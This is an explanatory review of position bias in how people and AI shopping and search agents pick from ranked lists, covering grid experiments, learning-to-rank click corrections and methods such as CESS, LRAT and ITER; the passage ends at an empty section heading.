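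According to a summary by the trade site Hospitality Net, rank affected which hotels people inspected but didn't necessarily affect their purchases directly. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people see a hotel in first place, 100 open its page and 5 book it. Another 1,000 see it in tenth place, 40 open its page and 2 book it. The hotel gets three fewer bookings in tenth place, but 5% of the people who open its page book it in both cases.

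This doesn't rule out rank trust. People may skip low-ranked hotels because they expect them to be worse, not just to save effort. Customers who reach the twentieth hotel may also be keener to book than those who stop at the first, which could hide a direct effect of rank on bookings.

### Agents inspect more listings but neglect the middle

Wadi and Ma compared human field data with 7,000 shopping sessions by agents running on five language models. Like people, the agents were less likely to inspect lower-ranked listings, but the effect was smaller. The agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle, a pattern not found in people.

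These findings are compatible if agents inspect listings much less often after the top of the list, then somewhat more often again at the end. For example, an agent might inspect the first listing 60% of the time, a middle one 30% and the last one 40%. We wouldn't expect this pattern from a person scrolling down the page, who usually passes the middle before reaching the end. We also wouldn't expect it from an agent that relied only on rank, because the last listing would then seem the least promising. Wadi and Ma compare the pattern to the U-shaped effect in long prompts.

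The researchers also varied the models' reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Position affected the final choice mainly at low effort. More effort reduced the disadvantage of middle listings for every model that had shown one. A company that lowers the setting to save money may therefore increase the bias.

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that the order of products shifted agents' choices, as did prices, ratings and persuasive messages. People seem to have been far less sensitive to these changes. The study ran more than 80,000 experiments with 17 agents, using software called ABxLab that alters a web page before the agent receives it.

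Wadi and Ma compared which listings agents and people inspect, while Cherep and colleagues measured which product agents choose. An agent could inspect more of the list than a person does and still choose between its final few candidates based on their order.

Agents may also look more sensitive than people because their choices are more consistent. People have tastes and habits that an experiment doesn't control, so any single change sways fewer of them. Cherep and colleagues found that agents follow simple rules and treat a stated preference, such as a tight budget, almost as a hard rule. An agent that chooses this way may respond strongly to everything on the page, including order.

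Other evidence doesn't settle whether people or AI agents have the stronger position bias. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, people showed more position bias than most models when choosing songs. But *A Cue's Hidden Price*, which measures how sellers can influence AI shoppers, found that the agents strongly favoured products listed first.

### Eight products on a grid

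The most detailed measurements come from *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, in which Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop called ACES. It displays eight products in two rows of four. The agent receives a screenshot, with instructions to examine all of it carefully, and chooses one product for "a typical person". The shop has no separate product pages, so the screenshot contains everything the agent needs.

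The researchers used eight real listings from each of eight categories, such as toothpaste and washing machines. For each category, they generated 500 versions of the page, with the products in random positions. They also randomly changed the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". This gave them nearly 4,000 choices from each model.

They then fitted the kind of model that Kim and colleagues used for pictures of shop shelves, which estimates separate effects for each product's row, column, labels, price, rating, reviews and identity. The table shows how often each agent would choose each position if the eight products were otherwise identical, calculated from those estimates. Without position bias, every figure would be 12.5%.

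| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, column 1 | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, column 2 | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, column 3 | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, column 4 | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 3% | 13% | 9% |
| Bottom row, column 2 | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Bottom row, column 3 | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Bottom row, column 4 | 5% | 4% | 12% |

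All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right.

These percentages are more reliable for showing which positions each model favours than for predicting what it would choose among eight identical products. The same estimates imply that Claude Sonnet 4 would pick a product rated 0.1 stars above seven identical ones about 18% of the time, but when the researchers ran that test, it did so 71% of the time. So a small difference can matter much more when nothing else distinguishes the products, and the same could be true of position. The fitted model also adds a row effect to a column effect, so it can't capture an effect specific to a corner.

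### Why a grid has no single top rank

In a vertical list, the first result is both the highest and the first a reader reaches. On a grid, "top" could mean the top row, the top-left corner or the product the shop ranked first.

If we number the ACES positions from left to right and then down, Claude Sonnet 4 favours the second, third and fourth positions over the first, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favours the seventh over the first. Moving a product from the bottom-right corner to the top left would multiply Claude's rate of choosing it by about two and a half, while moving it to the second or third place in the top row would multiply the rate by at least five.

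A product's place on the page also depends on screen size. If a wider window showed five products in each row instead of four, the fifth product would move from the start of the second row to the end of the first. Its rank would stay the same, but an agent that reads screenshots might treat it differently.

Rank trust therefore does not easily explain the column preferences. An agent that took a high rank as a sign of quality and assumed the shop ranked products from left to right should have preferred the top-left product. The preference for the top row could still come partly from rank trust, or it could come from how the model processes images.

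### How much is the top row worth?

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues converted each effect into a price. If moving a product to the top row makes an agent more likely to choose it, the seller can raise the price until that advantage disappears. The price can then rise by a factor of

λ = exp(row effect / price sensitivity)

For Claude Sonnet 4, the row effect is 1.224 and the price sensitivity is 1.623, so λ is about 2.13. A $10 product in the bottom row would be about as attractive as the same product at $21.30 in the top row. The table gives these price equivalents for each model.

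| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from bottom row to top row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| Add "Overall Pick" label | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Raise rating by 0.1 stars | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Double the number of reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| Add "Sponsored" label | −8% | −14% | −11% |

The 113% figure extrapolates beyond most of the data, because the random changes more than doubled only about 1% of prices. A large price equivalent can also mean that an agent is not very sensitive to price, and *A Cue's Hidden Price* warns against treating such figures as a direct measure of how strongly something influences a model. Here, though, price sensitivity explains little of the difference between models. If Gemini had been only as sensitive to price as Claude, its price equivalent for the top row would have been 24%, still far below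 Claude's 113%.

The row effect looks smaller when compared with ratings. Being in the top row helped a product about as much as an extra quarter of a star with Claude Sonnet 4, an eighth with GPT-4.1, and a sixteenth with Gemini. An agent can therefore still choose a clearly better-rated product from the bottom row, but position can easily determine whether it picks a product rated 4.5 or one rated 4.6.

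*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), which simulates a market where an AI agent chooses products, suggests a stronger position effect than this. It infers from a 77-to-23 split between the top and bottom halves of the page that position matters 8 to 10 times as much as the variation in quality and price. That split matches the ACES estimate for Claude Sonnet 4, but it describes identical products. It measures the position effect but not how strongly an agent responds to quality or price, so the inference doesn't follow. The estimated split for Gemini is also much more even, at 59 to 41.

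### Sponsored products

Shops sell high positions to advertisers, so an agent that treats a high position as evidence of quality has good reason to give it less weight when a product is sponsored. All three ACES models were less likely to choose a product with a "Sponsored" label. If a model would otherwise have chosen a product 10% of the time, the label reduced that to 8.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, 8.0% for GPT-4.1 and 7.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

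Advertisers usually get a better position and a "Sponsored" label together. By the ACES estimates, moving a product with a 10% share from the bottom row to the top row and adding the label would raise its share to about 25% with Claude and 20% with GPT-4.1. With Gemini, its share would rise only to about 11%, because the label cancels most of the benefit of the position.

The "Overall Pick" label had a much larger effect, raising the same 10% share to 24% with Claude, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini. The models responded to the shop's written recommendation, but this doesn't show that they also treat position as a recommendation. Measuring the position effect separately for sponsored and ordinary products could test this. If the effect came from rank trust, it should shrink when the label shows that the seller has paid for the position. The published estimates can't answer this because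 they rest on the assumption that position and labels act independently.

### New models, text lists and instructions

An update to a model can reverse its position bias. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, while the official release favoured the top row. The update also changed which products the model chose most often. A seller who had studied the preview version would have drawn the wrong conclusion about where to place a product for the official release.

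The reversal is also some evidence against the simple explanation that models learn from people to favour products higher in the list. Both versions presumably learned from much the same human writing, although later training could have strengthened or weakened any preference learned from it.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues first published *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* in August 2025 and revised it that October. A later poster for the paper covers the newer models Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Position effects again differ from model to model, and the newer models don't share one favoured position.

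The October version also tests agents that receive the products as a text list, with no images. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first product most, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third, so the bias doesn't depend on reading a screenshot. On the grid, Claude had preferred the middle columns, so the preferred position depends on the layout as well as the model.

In the poster's example, the products in the text list are also numbered from 1 to 8, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the text order.

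Telling the models to ignore position barely reduced the effect in either the grid or the text list. Adding an instruction to prioritise price made them much more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, but some position bias remained. The persistent bias suggests that the models weren't deliberately using position as evidence, since they could then have stopped when told to. This isn't conclusive, because the instruction didn't state that the order was random, and a model may not be able to control everything that influences its choice.

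### When a task has a right answer

Most ACES choices have no single right answer, but the researchers also set tasks that only one product could satisfy, such as finding the pink stapler, a particular brand or a product within a budget. They shuffled the positions in these tasks too. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made no mistakes, and Claude Sonnet 4 made mistakes only in the colour tasks, 3.8% of the time.

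The models were less reliable when they had to find the best option without being told what to look for. With seven identical products and one rated 0.1 stars higher, Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose the better one, but GPT-4.1 missed it 15% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 missed it 29% of the time. In tests of this kind, models sometimes overlooked the difference or treated it as a display error. The failure rates alone don't show whether position caused the wrong choices.

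Answering a factual question can resemble either task. If one result clearly contains the answer, order should matter little, as with finding the pink stapler. If two pages contradict each other and seem equally convincing, as in the Stellenbrook experiment, order may decide which one the agent accepts, as it does between similar products.

Findings about shopping agents are probably most relevant to how a search agent decides which page to open, since it also compares short descriptions that may all look promising. They are less relevant to what the agent believes after reading, because it can look for a third source when two pages contradict each other, whereas a shopper can reasonably settle for any of several good products.

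A shopping agent's preference for the top of a shop's page may not carry over to a list of web results. When Ye and colleagues had GPT-5.1 search the web for product recommendations, it didn't favour the first result.

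## How does learning to rank correct clicks for position?

Search companies train rankers, the models that order results, partly on logs of past clicks. Researchers call this learning to rank. Experts can also grade results by hand, but grading is slow, expensive, and hardly possible for private email searches. Clicks cost little to collect and come from the people who were searching.

A ranker that counts every click equally as evidence of relevance tends to reproduce the old ranking. In the example of documents A and B, A was relevant to 40% of readers and B to 60%, but in 1,000 searches A got 590 clicks at rank 1 and B got 348 at rank 2. A new ranker trained on those clicks would put A first again, where it would keep getting extra clicks for its position, so the next log would look much the same. A larger log would increase confidence in this wrong order without correcting it.

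One alternative is to compare each clicked result with the results above it that the reader skipped. Someone who skips the first two results and clicks the third presumably preferred the third. But Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) point out in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* that these comparisons always favour the lower result, so a ranker that learns only from them tends to reverse the old order.

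### Dividing by the chance of examination

The usual correction is inverse propensity scoring. The propensity is the chance that a reader examined the result, which is θ_k for rank k in the position-based model. Each click at rank k counts as 1/θ_k clicks. If a quarter of readers look at rank 5, a click there counts as four, representing the reader who clicked and three others who would have clicked if they had looked.

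In the position-based model, a reader clicks document d at rank k with probability θ_k γ_d, where γ_d is the document's relevance. Each view scores 1/θ_k if the reader clicks and 0 if they don't, so:

average score = θ_k γ_d × (1/θ_k) + (1 − θ_k γ_d) × 0

= γ_d

The average no longer depends on rank, so statisticians call the method unbiased. Each time a result is shown and not clicked, it scores zero whether or not the reader looked at it, so the analyst doesn't need to know which readers looked.

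To judge a new ranker, Joachims and colleagues take the rank it would give each clicked document, divide by the propensity of the original click, and add up the results. A lower total means the new ranker puts relevant documents nearer the top. Fitting click models traditionally requires many searches for the same query, but this method can learn from a query made only once.

Reweighting clicks also works when some clicks are mistaken. If readers click irrelevant results at the same rate at every rank, the scores are wrong, but the best ranker still scores highest given enough data. However, the method can't help a relevant page that never appears where anyone looks, because that page has no clicks to reweight.

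### Finding out how often people look

Shuffling the results at random is the most direct way to measure propensities, but the people who get the shuffled lists get worse results.

Swapping two results does less harm. Joachims and colleagues ran a search engine for scientific articles, and for seven days they swapped the top result with one from a random rank among the first 21. They then compared how often people clicked the same document at its new rank and at the top. If people clicked it 20% of the time at the top and 5% at rank 8, the propensity at rank 8 would be a quarter of that at rank 1. These ratios are enough, because multiplying every propensity by the same number doesn't change which ranker scores best. The lowest estimated ratio was about 0.12.

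They used these propensities to train a ranker on about 7,200 clicks collected over 21 days, then tested it on real users. The test merged the results of two rankers into one list and recorded which ranker's results people clicked more. The corrected ranker beat an uncorrected one on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102. It also beat the hand-tuned ranker that had produced the log, winning on 87 queries and losing on 48. The test was small, but it is good evidence because it measured what real people chose.

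A company can often avoid new experiments by using variation already in its logs, a method called intervention harvesting. If it has tried several rankers, the same document may have appeared at rank 2 for some people and rank 5 for others who made the same query. The method works less well if the document moved for a reason connected to its relevance, such as the searcher's location.

Other methods estimate relevance and examination together. Expectation-maximisation alternates between estimating the two, as it does when fitting click models. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (Ai, Bi and colleagues, 2018) introduced the dual learning algorithm, which trains two models together. One learns relevance from clicks divided by the estimated chance of examination, and the other learns examination from clicks divided by estimated relevance. This requires no experiment,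 but an error in either model can distort the other.

A newer method uses a language model to estimate relevance. In *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data*, Petrov, Murtagh and Nagesh (2025) had GPT-4o-mini score the relevance of results from 8,439 searches on the travel site Viator on a scale of 0 to 100. They compared click rates at different positions among results with the same score. Viator shows its results in a grid, and the estimated chance that a user examined a result rose by about 10% from the third to the fourth cell of the second row. A model that assumes examination simply declines with rank would have missed this rise.

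This method assumes that, among results with the same score, those at the top are no more relevant than those lower down. But Viator's ranker may use information that the language model doesn't have. The top results would then be more relevant than their scores suggest, and the method would underestimate how often people look further down. Petrov and colleagues found nearly identical curves for results scored as excellent, good and fair, which is reassuring, although an error of the same size in all three groups would also produce matching curves. They hadn't yet tested a ranker trained this way with live users.

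### Why division fails when readers trust the ranking

Suppose the analyst in the example of A and B knows that readers always examine rank 1 and examine rank 2 exactly 60% of the time. Dividing the click rates by these propensities leaves A at 0.59 and raises B from 0.348 to 0.58. A, the worse document, still leads because the division doesn't remove the clicks it got from readers who trusted its rank.

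Vardasbi and colleagues proved that no other choice of propensities solves this in general. For two equally relevant documents to have equal corrected click rates, the divisor at rank 2 must equal the click rate at rank 2 divided by the click rate at rank 1. For the example's readers, that ratio is 0.06/0.35, or 0.17, for two useless documents, and 0.54/0.95, or 0.57, for two perfect ones. To choose the divisor, the analyst would have to know a document's relevance, which is what they are trying to estimate. The only exception is when rank changes clicks on relevant and irrelevant results in the same proportion.

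Their solution, the affine correction, subtracts before it divides:

estimated relevance = (click rate − β_k) / α_k

As in the trust model, β_k is the click rate of a completely irrelevant document at rank k, and α_k is how much higher the rate is for a completely relevant one. Subtracting β_k from a document's click rate and dividing by α_k gives the true values for both documents, (0.59 − 0.35)/0.60 = 0.40 for A and (0.348 − 0.06)/0.48 = 0.60 for B.

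| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw click rate | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Division by the chance of examination | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Agarwal and colleagues' correction | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Affine correction | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The third row is an earlier attempt to correct for trust. It also multiplies each click by ε⁺_k/(ε⁺_k + ε⁻_k), which is the chance that the click was on a relevant result if half of all results are relevant. It ranks A and B correctly, but it can put less relevant documents in the wrong order. An irrelevant document at rank 1 would score 0.26, while one with a relevance of 0.2 at rank 2 would score 0.23.

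With the affine correction, a view without a click counts against a document. At rank 1, a click adds 1.08 and a view without one subtracts 0.58. At rank 2, the figures are 1.96 and 0.125. The penalty is larger at rank 1 because even useless documents get many clicks there, so the lack of a click is stronger evidence against a document.

The correction needs only the products θ_k ε⁺_k and θ_k ε⁻_k, which Vardasbi and colleagues estimate directly, so the analyst doesn't have to separate the effect of looking from the effect of trusting.

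Swaps alone can't determine the exact values of α and β, but they can still be used to put documents in the right order. In the example, the swapped lists give a ratio of 1.25 and a lower limit of 275 clicks per 1,000 views. Setting α to 1.25 and β to 0.275 at rank 1, and α to 1 and β to 0 at rank 2, gives 0.25 for A and 0.35 for B. Both figures are too low, but ranking only requires the correct order, and B is correctly ahead of A.

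Vardasbi and colleagues tested the affine correction on up to eight million simulated clicks, and it came closer to the best possible ranking than the earlier methods. But the simulated readers behaved exactly as the trust model assumes, so the test doesn't show how well the correction would work with real people.

### Rare clicks with large weights

A correction method that is right on average can still be badly wrong on a particular click log. If only 1% of readers examine a rank, the method counts each click there as 100 clicks, so one accidental click can outweigh dozens of deliberate ones near the top.

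With inverse propensity scoring, the score from showing a document once has a variance of γ/θ − γ², where γ is the document's relevance and θ is the probability that a user looks at its rank. For a document with a relevance of 0.5, the variance is 0.25 if everyone looks and 4.75 if only a tenth of users do. The analyst would need to show the document 19 times as often at the lower rank to get an equally precise estimate.

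**Clipping** limits the weights by treating every propensity below a chosen floor as equal to the floor. With a floor of 0.1, no click counts as more than ten. This introduces some bias: if the true propensity is 0.02, a document with a relevance of 0.5 gets an estimate of 0.1 on average. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, the uncorrected ranker did better than the unclipped correction when there were few clicks, and clipping improved the correction. As the number of clicks grew, the uncorrected ranker hardly improved, while the corrected one approached a ranker trained on complete relevance grades. Overestimating small propensities also did less harm than underestimating them.

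A new ranker may still be worse than the one a company already has. Gupta developed a training method that guards against this, even when users don't behave as the click model assumes, by limiting how far the new ranking can move from the old one. This limit may also hold back improvements.

**Doubly robust estimation** starts from a prediction of relevance and uses the data to correct it:

estimate = g + (e/θ)(r − g)

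Here g is the predicted relevance, e is 1 if the reader examined the result and 0 if not, and r is 1 if they found it relevant and 0 if not. The analyst averages the estimate over all views.

Suppose 1,000 people get a page with a document whose true relevance is 0.6, and 200 of them examine it, so θ is 0.2. The document is relevant to 120 of the 200. If the model predicted a relevance of 0.5, the correction adds (120 × 0.5 − 80 × 0.5)/(0.2 × 1,000), or 0.1, which brings the estimate to 0.6.

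If the analyst wrongly believes that θ is 0.4, inverse propensity scoring gives 120/400, or 0.3, while the doubly robust estimate is 0.55. If the model had predicted 0.6, the correction would have been zero and the doubly robust estimate exactly right, despite the wrong θ. The doubly robust estimate is therefore right on average if either the prediction or the propensity is right. It also varies less when the prediction is good, because the correction is then small.

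Click logs make this harder because they don't record whether a reader examined a result without clicking it. Versions for search have to estimate the chance of examination, so they depend on that estimate more than is apparent from the simple formula.

### The test on Baidu's logs

Most evidence for these corrections comes from simulations. Researchers take search results that experts have graded, simulate clicks on them with a click model, and check whether the correction recovers the grades. Search companies rarely publish large click logs, so Baidu's release of more than 1.2 billion sessions allowed a much more realistic test.

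Baidu's researchers found that four standard corrections did no better overall than an uncorrected ranker. But all the rankers they compared scored lower than a random ordering, and they took the propensities for inverse propensity scoring from a software library instead of estimating them from Baidu's clicks.

In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison more carefully. They removed placeholder results, which made up about a fifth of the data, trained rankers on 1.8 million sessions, and tuned each method separately. They first checked whether there was position bias to correct, using three methods based on documents that had appeared at several ranks and one based on expectation-maximisation. All four showed a strong bias towards the top results.

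They judged the rankers by the same expert grades and top-ten measure that Shichao Ma later used in a test on these logs. The table gives the scores for rankers that took their input from a language model the researchers had trained. For comparison, a random order scores 6.69 and BM25 scores 9.54.

| What the ranker learned from | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on each result separately | 7.55 | 7.44 to 7.66 |
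| Clicks across the whole list | 7.84 | 7.89 |
| Comparisons between pairs of results | 8.23 | 8.22 |

The choice among the three training methods mattered much more than the correction for position. Inverse propensity scoring produced the lowest score in the first row, so it made that ranker worse.

Corrections had larger effects when Hager and colleagues applied them while training the language model itself, and several made its rankings worse. The best model, trained on whole lists without correction, scored 8.48. Inverse propensity scoring reduced this to 7.45 and dual learning to 7.80. When the model was trained on each result separately, it scored 7.25 without correction. Inverse propensity scoring lowered that to 6.30, below the score of a random order, while a click model with separate parts for relevance and examination raised it to 7.46.

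Yet for the rankers in the table's first row, every correction improved predictions of which results people would click. The methods had captured a real effect of position, but this did little to bring the rankings closer to the experts' judgments.

Ma noted about the later test that experts' grades may differ from what searchers want. That would also help explain why the live test by Joachims and colleagues, which relied on users' choices, had a better outcome. Another possible reason is that the rankers learned from results in Baidu's top ten, while the experts also graded results from much further down. Only 13% of the graded queries appeared in the training data.

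The study also tested only corrections based on the position-based model. If Baidu's users trusted high-ranked results, dividing by a propensity couldn't have removed the bias this caused, however well the four estimates agreed. We can't tell from this study whether the affine correction would have done better.

### When can clicks separate relevance from examination?

As with click models, a correction can tell relevance from examination only if documents move between ranks or similar documents appear at different ranks. In *Advancing Neural Click Models for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, Hager (2026) explains why relying on similar documents is risky. The more features a model uses, the less likely documents at different ranks are to resemble each other. A neural network can also give nearly identical documents very different scores. Hager therefore considers deliberately swapping documents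 between ranks essential in many practical settings.

Researchers disagree about whether a good existing ranker makes its own clicks harder to learn from. If the ranker nearly always puts the best documents at the top, relevance and position are strongly correlated in the click log. Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva (2026), in *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank*, treat this as a serious problem for existing corrections. Hager disagrees because simulations showed such harm only when the click model described users wrongly. Hager also attributes most of an earlier contrary finding to a flawed simulation. Giving more weight to documents that rarely appeared at a given rank reduces the harm but doesn't remove it.

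Models that allow for more complicated behaviour may help. On the Baidu data, Hager found that some click models in which one result affects the next were about as good at ranking documents as strong methods that learn from whole lists.

Islam and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't use propensities. A first model predicts each document's old rank from its features. If it predicts rank 5 for a document that was at rank 2, the three-place difference can't be due to those features. A second model then uses these differences and the features to separate the effect of position from that of relevance. The method did better than existing corrections on standard benchmarks and real industrial data.

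The method's weakness is that the differences in position may not be random. A document may have been ranked three places higher by chance, or because the old ranker predicted that this particular person would want it. In the second case, part of what the method removes as position bias could be real relevance.

In *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, Gong, Ai and colleagues (2026) correct for position bias and trust bias together. They use doubly robust estimation and add a penalty during training when information about these biases leaks into the relevance scores. On a Yahoo benchmark with both biases simulated, their ranker scored 0.740 on a scale where 1 is a perfect order, compared with 0.715 for dual learning. With only position bias simulated, it scored 0.756, and the best competing method scored 0.751.

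The larger gain when trust is present fits what Vardasbi and colleagues proved about the limits of division. Despite this gain, the method's estimates of how often readers looked were off by 0.24 on average, only slightly better than dual learning's 0.25.

### What this means for the lists agents receive

These corrections to human clicks also affect AI agents whose search tools learned from those clicks. Petrov and colleagues warn that a new ranker can inherit and reinforce the biases of earlier ones. Outsiders can't easily tell how much bias remains in a commercial search engine because they don't have its logs or training details.

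Companies can also train rankers on relevance judgments from language models, which don't depend on a result's position in an earlier list. Hager notes that parts of Microsoft's Bing already use such judgments. These judgments have other biases, including a preference for text written by language models, and adding the query's keywords to an irrelevant page can lead a model to judge it relevant.

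If past clicks have kept A above B, an agent that reads both pages can still find out that B is better. But an agent whose search tool returns only one result would never see B, even if it had no position bias of its own.

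## Which corrections work when the reader is an AI agent?

Corrections for human clicks adjust a click log so that a new ranker can learn from it. With an agent, the correction might instead apply to a conclusion based on the few pages the agent read, the search tool that supplies the pages, or the agent's own behaviour. A method that works for one of these may not help with the others.

### Estimating what the unread pages say

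An agent that reads mostly the top results can give a one-sided account of a disputed question. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao and colleagues propose a correction called CESS (Causal Evidence Selection Correction). Each document in a fixed pool has a score between −1 and 1 for the side it supports, and CESS aims to estimate the pool's average score when the agent has read only a few of the documents.

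1. Before the search, a model predicts the score of every document in the pool. The average prediction, m̄, is the first estimate.
2. During the search, the software records p, the probability of choosing the document that the agent went on to read, and s, the probability that the search would last that long.
3. Each document the agent reads reveals the error in its prediction. CESS divides that error by N × p × s, where N is the number of documents in the pool, and averages the results over K, the maximum number of rounds.
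4. CESS adds only a fraction of this correction, λ, to the first estimate. This is called shrinkage, and it limits the damage when a few documents produce a wild correction.

As a formula, with Y for a document's actual score and m for its predicted score:

estimate = m̄ + λ × (1/K) Σ (Y − m)/(N p s)

With λ at 1, this is the doubly robust estimate that researchers use for clicks, extended to a search with several rounds.

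Suppose the pool has ten documents, the search has two rounds, and the first estimate is 0. The agent first reads a document it had a 25% chance of choosing. The document scores 1 instead of the predicted 0.5, so it contributes 0.5/(10 × 0.25), or 0.2. The agent then had an 80% chance of continuing and, if it continued, a 5% chance of choosing the second document, which scores −1 instead of the predicted −0.5. That contributes −0.5/(10 × 0.05 × 0.8), or −1.25. The average contribution is about −0.53, and with λ at 0.5 the final estimate is −0.26. A plain average of the two documents' scores would be 0. The second document has more weight because it represents the documents this agent tends to miss.

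The main test used 200 questions from medical reviews and 3,169 studies. Each search covered four rounds. The last column shows how much the estimate changed between listing supporting studies first and listing opposing studies first.

| Method | Average error | Change with order |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 0.257 | 0 |
| Average of the studies read | 0.174 | 0.245 |
| Propensity weighting | 0.188 | 0.257 |
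| Doubly robust, without shrinkage | 0.189 | 0.263 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.148 |

CESS reduced the error by 9.2% and the effect of order by 39.4% compared with averaging the studies the agent read. Propensity weighting and the doubly robust estimate without shrinkage both did worse than no correction. With only four observations, one unlikely choice can dominate the result.

The gains look much larger in a second test, in which the researchers connected CESS to a public agent called Open Deep Research and gave it 36 debatable claims. After two documents, CESS reduced the error by 60%, from 0.573 to 0.229, and the effect of order by 87%. But the predictions alone had an error of 0.240 and no sensitivity to order, since they don't depend on what the agent reads. Nearly all of the improvement in accuracy therefore came from predicting the scores of the whole pool rather than from correcting for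 the agent's choices.

In searches of up to ten rounds, a cruder method had a lower error than CESS (0.243 compared with 0.310), although order affected it more. This method averaged the documents read and moved the result three-quarters of the way towards the typical answer to other questions. A separate comparison covered CESS and simple shrinkage in 28 settings. When the two had the same error, CESS was clearly less sensitive to order in 10 settings and never clearly more sensitive. When they were equally sensitive to order, CESS had a clearly higher error in 10 settings and a clearly lower one in 3.

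### A corrected estimate can't measure the effect of order

Suppose the average score of the pool is 0.1, but the documents the agent reads average 0.5 when supporting documents come first and −0.3 when opposing documents come first. The order has changed the average score of what the agent read by 0.8. A perfect correction would turn both averages into 0.1, so the difference between the corrected estimates would be zero.

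Xiao and colleagues prove that this always happens, on average, if the corrected estimate equals the pool average in expectation however the agent searches.

Another 4,800 searches used a random choice of documents in place of the agent's, a fixed ten rounds in place of its decision to stop, or both. These searches directly measured how much the agent's choices changed what it read. The differences between corrected estimates had rank correlations of only 0.27 and 0.24 with the measured effects for the two models.

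### Who can record the probabilities?

The researchers knew the selection probabilities because their own software assigned each document a probability and randomly drew a document using those probabilities. They had to replace the public agent's search tool to do this.

A commercial agent typically writes some reasoning and then names a page to open. Its developer could estimate the chance of each choice by running the same step many times, though this would be expensive. An outsider who sees only the answer and its citations can't do this. In one simulation, estimated probabilities worked about as well as exact ones, but the simulated choices depended on features the researchers could observe.

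If the agent would never open some of the pages, reweighting the others can't reveal what those pages contain, so CESS gives a range instead of a single figure. In a simulation where the choice involved no randomness, the search could reach only 3.6% of documents on average. For scores between −1 and 1, the resulting range is about 1.93 wide out of a possible 2, which rules out almost no scores. The open web also has no fixed pool of documents. CESS therefore seems best suited to audits of closed collections, where someone controls the search software and can list every document.

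### Training a search tool on what agents open

Zhou and colleagues use agents' behaviour to improve the search tool. Their method, LRAT, takes a search that led to an opening and treats the opened document as a good result and the other listed documents as bad ones. A language model then reads what the agent wrote after opening the document and discards the example if the document didn't help. The remaining examples get more weight if the agent wrote more:

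weight ∝ 1 − 2^(−l/β)

Here l is the length of the agent's reasoning and β is the median length. Reasoning of median length gets half of the maximum weight, and reasoning twice as long gets three-quarters. Search companies similarly treat a long visit to a page as a sign that the page was useful.

The training data came from successful runs by Tongyi-DeepResearch. The table shows the percentage of questions each agent answered correctly using a small search model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, before and after this training.

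| Agent | InfoSeek-Eval | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 52.7 → 68.0 | 17.8 → 23.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40.0 → 47.0 | 9.0 → 12.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 58.7 → 78.3 | 38.2 → 48.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 67.7 → 82.0 | 43.9 → 54.6 |

These are large gains, and they carry over to agents that supplied no training data. The gains were usually smaller with a second search model, and one agent didn't improve at all on BrowseComp-Plus.

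LRAT makes no correction for position, because Zhou and colleagues regard unopened results as genuine rejections. If some aren't, training on them can do harm. Suppose two pages are equally useful, and the agent opens the first and doesn't need the second. LRAT labels the second page as bad, so the new search tool ranks it lower and the next agent is even less likely to open it, which is the same loop that human clicks create.

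The training runs used the search tool's normal order, so the labels could contain this bias. Zhou and colleagues simulated several rounds of collecting runs and retraining, and the success rate kept rising. That is good evidence that the labels are right on average, but some useful pages could still fall in the ranking while the average improves. Shuffling the results in some of the training runs would be an easy safeguard, because a page's label then couldn't systematically depend on its rank.

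*ITER* treats unopened results more cautiously. If the agent opens a document later in the run, the document counts as a good result for the search just before it was opened. Documents the agent never opens count only as weak negative examples. Pages the agent has already read and found useful become negative examples for later searches, since showing them again adds nothing.

In *ITER*'s own tests with Tongyi-DeepResearch, agents using its search tool answered 78.7% of InfoSeek-Eval questions correctly, compared with 72.0% for LRAT. On BrowseComp-Plus, the figures were 49.2% and 43.7%. However, *ITER*'s search tool also receives the original question, the agent's latest reasoning and its earlier queries. A version given only the current query scored 72.0% and 45.3% on the two benchmarks, so most of the gain seems to come from the extra context rather than the better labels.

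*Navigation-Informed Embeddings* describes a method that can work without data on unopened results. It treats the last document an agent retrieved before answering as a good result. Four people checked 1,000 of these documents and judged that 26% lacked the right evidence. Even so, training on the last documents alone raised the share of supporting documents in the top 20 from 72.2% to 76.9%. The method still learns the agent's habits, so if an agent tends to stop at the first plausible page, the search tool may learn to supply plausible pages.

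### Asking again in a different order

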